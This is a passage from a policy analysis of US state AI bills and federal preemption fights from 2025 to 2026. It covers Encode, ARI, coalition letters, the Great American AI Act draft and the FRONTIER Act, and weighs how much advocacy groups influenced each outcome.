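The votes don't show that it did. The table includes bills on one agenda for comparison.

| Bill | Subject | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | 58–1 in the Senate on the 2026 amendments | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Unanimous in the House; five senators opposed | Law |
| Utah HB 286 | Both | Unanimous in committee | Died |
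| Nebraska LB 1083 | Both, then chatbots only | 7–0 in committee for the chatbot version | Died |
| Nebraska LB 525 | Chatbots and farm data | 49–0 | Law |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Both, then children only | Unanimous in House committees for both; 94–0 in the House for children only | Died in the Senate |

All the successful frontier model bills were in states run by Democrats, where sponsors had less reason to fear the White House. The bills that combined the AI ethics and catastrophic risk agendas were all in Republican states. Comparing the two groups therefore mostly shows the effect of party and federal pressure.

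A frontier model bill can win Republican votes without including rules for children. In Illinois, every House Republican who voted on such a bill supported it. But Republicans are in the minority there and could not have stopped the bill by themselves. A Republican legislator in Utah would have taken a larger risk by defying the White House.

Tennessee comes closest to a fair test, because legislators considered the same bill with and without its rules on catastrophic risk. The House committees were already unanimous, so cutting those rules could not have won more votes there. The narrower version cleared a Senate committee by only 6 to 3, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1898* (2026). That doesn't show that the cut lost votes, because the White House's involvement was known by then and the committees have different members.

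Child safety bills did not pass easily on their own in Tennessee. *Research Plan* (2026), from the state's commission on intergovernmental relations (TACIR), describes two other bills on chatbots and AI training that legislators turned into studies. The only chatbot bill to become law that session bars chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals. The narrowed HB 1898, which no longer mentioned catastrophes, may therefore have failed simply because it regulated chatbot companies.

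A better comparison would need two bills in one Republican legislature in the same session, one requiring plans only for catastrophic risk and the other requiring the same plans for children as well. Researchers could also describe one version or the other to randomly chosen legislators and ask how they would vote. The groups could run a similar test in their own polls by showing half the respondents a description that leaves out children.

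Combining child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill also made it easier for opponents to remove part of it. In Nebraska and Tennessee, legislators could drop the rules on catastrophic risk and still say they were protecting children. The narrowed Tennessee bill kept some useful provisions. Companies would have published risk assessments, and the attorney general would have received reports of chatbot incidents, but nobody would have had to report the theft of a frontier model. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* predicts a narrower version of the Utah bill next session, and Fiefia and his allies will have to decide whether to keep both sets of rules.

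## The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

Congress could ban AI laws in all 50 states at once, whereas the White House had to press Utah and Tennessee one at a time. Some members of Congress have tried repeatedly to pass such a ban since May 2025. Encode and other dual-agenda groups helped organize the opposition to the first attempt, which offered the states' defenders almost nothing in return. The groups have been less united since June 2026, when two House members began offering federal rules on frontier AI in exchange for limits on state laws.

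### The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans put a clause in that year's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. They used the budget bill because the Senate can pass a bill of this kind with a simple majority, while opponents can hold up most other bills unless 60 senators agree to proceed. But the clauses of such a bill have to concern federal money.

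Senators therefore tied the ban to broadband grants. Encode AI (2025) explained that after a late revision, the ban applied only to states that took a share of $500 million in new money. But by Encode's reading, a state that accepted any of it would also risk its share of the $42.5 billion already in the programme. If the states split both sums evenly, each would gain $10 million and risk losing $850 million. If Encode was right, a well-advised state with AI laws would have refused the new money, so the ban might have reached fewer states than its backers hoped.

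Encode, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led a coalition letter against the clause. When Common Sense Media (2025) announced it on 21 May, 77 organizations had joined, and by 28 June more than 140 had. The organizations wrote that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control", and gave sexualized AI companions, social media algorithms and protection for whistleblowers as examples of what states could no longer regulate.

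The organizers' announcements were about children and families and did not mention bioweapons or loss of control. But the ban also threatened SB 53, a California bill that Encode was sponsoring at the time. Encode could defend the bill without persuading any of the parents' groups that AI might cause a catastrophe.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

On 28 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, publicized the letter and cited high school students whose classmates had been victims of AI-generated sexual images. She then negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. The compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted child safety laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

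Encode, Common Sense Media, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led a new letter on 30 June, backed by more than 130 organizations. They argued that the exemption was nearly worthless because laws written to deal with AI burden it by design. One of their examples was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI copies of their voices and likenesses. Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, had more reason than most senators to defend that law.

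Blackburn abandoned the compromise that day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Judging by the timing, the groups could have changed her mind, but people with more power also opposed the ban. Seventeen Republican governors had written to congressional leaders against it, and a Republican senator probably worries more about her own party's governors than about a nonprofit with three employees. Forty attorneys general from both parties had also written to congressional leaders against the ban. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led a letter from 260 state lawmakers, with signers in every state, which Encode AI applauded.

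The 99 votes are also weak evidence of how many senators anyone persuaded. Once Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, the ban was likely to lose, and few senators had a reason to go on record for it. The contest was for the few Republicans who could have defeated the ban earlier, and they have not explained in detail what influenced them.

Encode can reasonably claim that it helped assemble a large and varied coalition in under six weeks, and that a Republican senator quoted the result. Its claim to have coordinated the wider campaign is harder to check, because Revanur's account is the only public evidence of Billen's monthly calls with allies. The calls may well have mattered, since a campaign needs someone to circulate drafts, collect signatures and tell allies which senators are wavering. But Common Sense Media has many more public supporters, and its name came first on the letters.

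### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In November, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI to replace the states' separate rules (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders considered adding a ban to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members dislike voting against.

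Some members of Congress objected before any text appeared. Matsui's office (2025) released a letter on 26 November asking the leaders of both parties to keep a moratorium out of the defence bill and opposing the executive order that Trump was preparing. The bill's text, published on 7 December, did not preempt state AI laws.

Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) later credited this defeat to a revolt by "state legislators, attorneys general, and the public". Demand Progress is a progressive campaign group with reason to praise advocates, so its decision to credit others suggests that advocacy groups were not the main cause. ARI reported the result at the time, but there is less evidence of what it and Encode did in this round than in the fight over the budget bill.

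Trump signed his executive order that December. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, but he can have federal lawyers challenge them and have his staff lobby against new ones, as they did in Utah. He still needed Congress to ban state AI laws.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a federal ban on state AI laws. According to Biometric Update, it would have let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. States could also have decided where companies build data centres and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not have regulated the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

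### The three-year freeze of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was built on a similar distinction. They were asking for comments before formally introducing a bill.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal to bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models. Federal rules, which state attorneys general could enforce, would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also preempt a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data.

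In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks or pay up to $1 million a day. A month-long violation could therefore cost about $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The draft also provided for federal rules on audits, which SB 53 lacks.

Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups asked Congress on 18 June to reject the draft. They argued that nobody can separate development from use in this way, because developers make models behave safely mostly through training. A state that bars chatbots from helping with bioweapons, or lending software from rejecting people because of their race, is in effect telling the developer how to train the system. The groups noted that critics of AB 1064, California's bill on chatbots and children, had already complained that it would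 force companies to change how they train models.

They exaggerated when they called training the only way to stop a model from doing something dangerous. A company can also filter a chatbot's answers or stop offering it to minors, and a lender can stop using a biased program. But their point about lawsuits holds even if the courts would eventually side with the states. An attorney general with a small budget might not bring a case if a rich company could spend years arguing about what "development" means.

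State officials raised some of the same objections. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes their fear of losing their powers again. About 200 state legislators from both parties sent a letter two days before Demand Progress sent its own. ARI (2026) hosts the legislators' letter on its website. The legislators feared losing laws against AI that discriminates against workers or home buyers. The signers included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed bill.

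In the week Trahan released the draft, ARI also launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor under state legislation into a ceiling.

Other opponents used polls. Gizmodo reported one by the Tech Oversight Project in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk. That wording probably encouraged opposition, so the figure is perhaps lower than expected.

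### Who signed in 2025 and in 2026

Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute had all signed the letter of 30 June 2025, but none of them signed the letter that Demand Progress organized. The table compares the two lists of signatories.

| Organization | Main interest | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Both agendas | Yes | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Both agendas | Yes | No |
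| Future of Life Institute | Catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Common Sense Media | Children | Yes | Yes |
| Young People's Alliance | Young people | Yes | Yes |
| Data & Society | AI ethics | Yes | Yes |
| AI Now Institute | AI ethics | No | Yes |
| AFSCME and SEIU | Labour | No | Yes |
| Institute for Family Studies | Conservative family policy | Yes | No |

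Each list has more than 130 names, but only about 40 organizations are on both. Fairplay, which had helped lead the first letter of 2025, is on neither. The 2026 list has more unions, environmental groups and economic justice organizations, but several conservative family groups, including the Center for Arizona Policy, had dropped out. Many Republicans signed the state legislators' letter, so conservative opposition continued, but no longer through the same coalition.

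A group may not have signed the letter for a mundane reason, such as an unanswered email. ARI clearly agreed with the letter's main demand, because it was paying for advertisements that made the same demand. Encode's view of the June draft is less clear, because it does not seem to have published a statement on it. Its comments the following month suggest, but do not prove, that it was trying to negotiate the bill's wording, which would have given it some reason not to join a letter asking Congress to reject the bill.

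The Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter even though Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the organization, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. The organization thought the federal rules were too weak to justify preempting the states.

The 2026 letter also covered more of both agendas than the 2025 announcements had. Its signers wrote about biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as deepfakes, suicide and biased hiring, even though the best-known dual-agenda group did not help write the letter and an organization from outside the catastrophic-risk camp led it.

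### Why blocking is easier than replacing

Groups can campaign together against a bill as long as each prefers current law to the bill, even if they disagree about what would be better. To campaign together for a new federal law, they all have to prefer the same text to current law.

Suppose a children's group, a tenants' group and a biosecurity group each care about one state AI law. A federal ban on all such laws would block all three, so all three groups oppose it. The sponsor then narrows the ban to state laws on frontier models and offers a stronger federal law in their place. The biosecurity group gains. The children's group loses nothing and may prefer to work on other issues. The tenants' group fears that Congress will block its law next. The three groups no longer share a position, even though none of them has changed its views on AI.

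It is also easier to block a measure in Congress than to pass one. Supporters of preemption had to keep their clause in the legislation through two chambers and every round of negotiation, so opponents needed to remove it only once.

Demand Progress and its partners asked for "a strong federal floor" that states could build on, but did not say which duties it should contain. ARI made a specific demand, for mandatory audits, in its September letter to the Senate, which had 20 signers. The letter may have had fewer signers because its organizer was busier or the deadline was shorter. Still, it would probably be hard to find 130 organizations, from unions to musicians' groups, that agree on how to audit a frontier model.

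Sponsors in Congress have meanwhile made preemption narrower and offered more for it:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws | 10 years | Nothing |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | AI laws that unduly burden AI systems | 5 years | Broadband money |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Safety frameworks, rules on audits, daily fines |
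| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No end date | Safety frameworks, independent verification, emergency powers |

### The FRONTIER Act and the split over what to accept

Groups focused on AI safety saw some appeal in the June draft, but consumer advocates did not. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that it was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). He wanted Congress to fix the draft. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) dismissed the whole draft as a "weak and convoluted regulatory state" that would let companies do as they liked.

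Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part of the draft on frontier models and introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Under its main additions, as summarized by BillTrack50, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess whether the very largest developers were controlling catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and states would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

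The revision won over at least one earlier opponent. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had said that the June draft's preemption reached too far. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Trahan's office, the sponsors narrowed it in response, and Public Knowledge then backed the bill. This is better evidence of influence than a long list of signatures because the legislator who made the change ties it to a named group's objection, though Trahan had an interest in appearing to listen.

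Encode was also fairly positive. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Trahan's office, Encode's Nathan Calvin called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft and credited its authors with taking feedback seriously. He said some important issues remained but didn't name them. Trahan's staff chose the quotation for a release made up of praise, so it may leave out Encode's sharper criticisms.

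ARI was less satisfied. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the revisions but made several objections:

- Preemption would begin at once, although the market for independent verification might take years to develop.
- The June draft's freeze would have ended after three years, but this one would never end.
- Loose drafting might let courts apply it to laws that protect patients and consumers.
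- Whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.
- Developers would still decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks.

The timing problem would be easy to fix but serious if left alone. If the bill overrode Illinois's audits immediately and the first federal verifiers received their licences two years later, nobody outside the companies would have to check their safety plans in the meantime. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill much more warmly than ARI did, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

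ARI and Encode both think the bill is an improvement and want changes. They differ in emphasis, and perhaps in how much each will say publicly while the sponsors are still taking comments, but they do not seem to disagree about principles. Encode still faces a real tradeoff, because the bill's narrower preemption applies mainly to the kind of law it has spent three years promoting. If Congress passed the bill, Encode would give up its state victories and the chance to win stronger laws in other states in return for national rules that a later Congress could weaken.

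Advocates for people facing discrimination have a different worry, because Trahan's office did not mention civil rights when it listed child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement among the powers that states would keep. A ban limited to catastrophic risk should leave discrimination laws alone, but the bill would do nothing new for the people those laws protect. These advocates have little reason to spend effort on it unless they expect Encode to help with a discrimination bill later.

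### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record that runs to September, shows no action on the bill after the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced.

In September, senators were discussing a stronger version that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The duty of care resembles the central rule of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Catastrophic-risk groups might therefore have gotten from Congress a rule they had failed to get from California, but states would have lost the freedom to go further.

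Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the senators disagreed over how far the law should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Nothing suggests that a coalition letter caused the talks to stall.

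Democrats then won control of Congress, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many bills on AI systems and data centres. Unless members pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A Democratic majority makes a ban like that of 2025 much less likely but leaves open what Congress should pass instead. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had already reported in June that the party was split between members who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. President Trump can veto whatever they pass, and he has wanted a single national standard since 2025. A federal law on frontier AI will therefore probably need some preemption to get his signature,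 and Encode and ARI will have to say how much they would accept.
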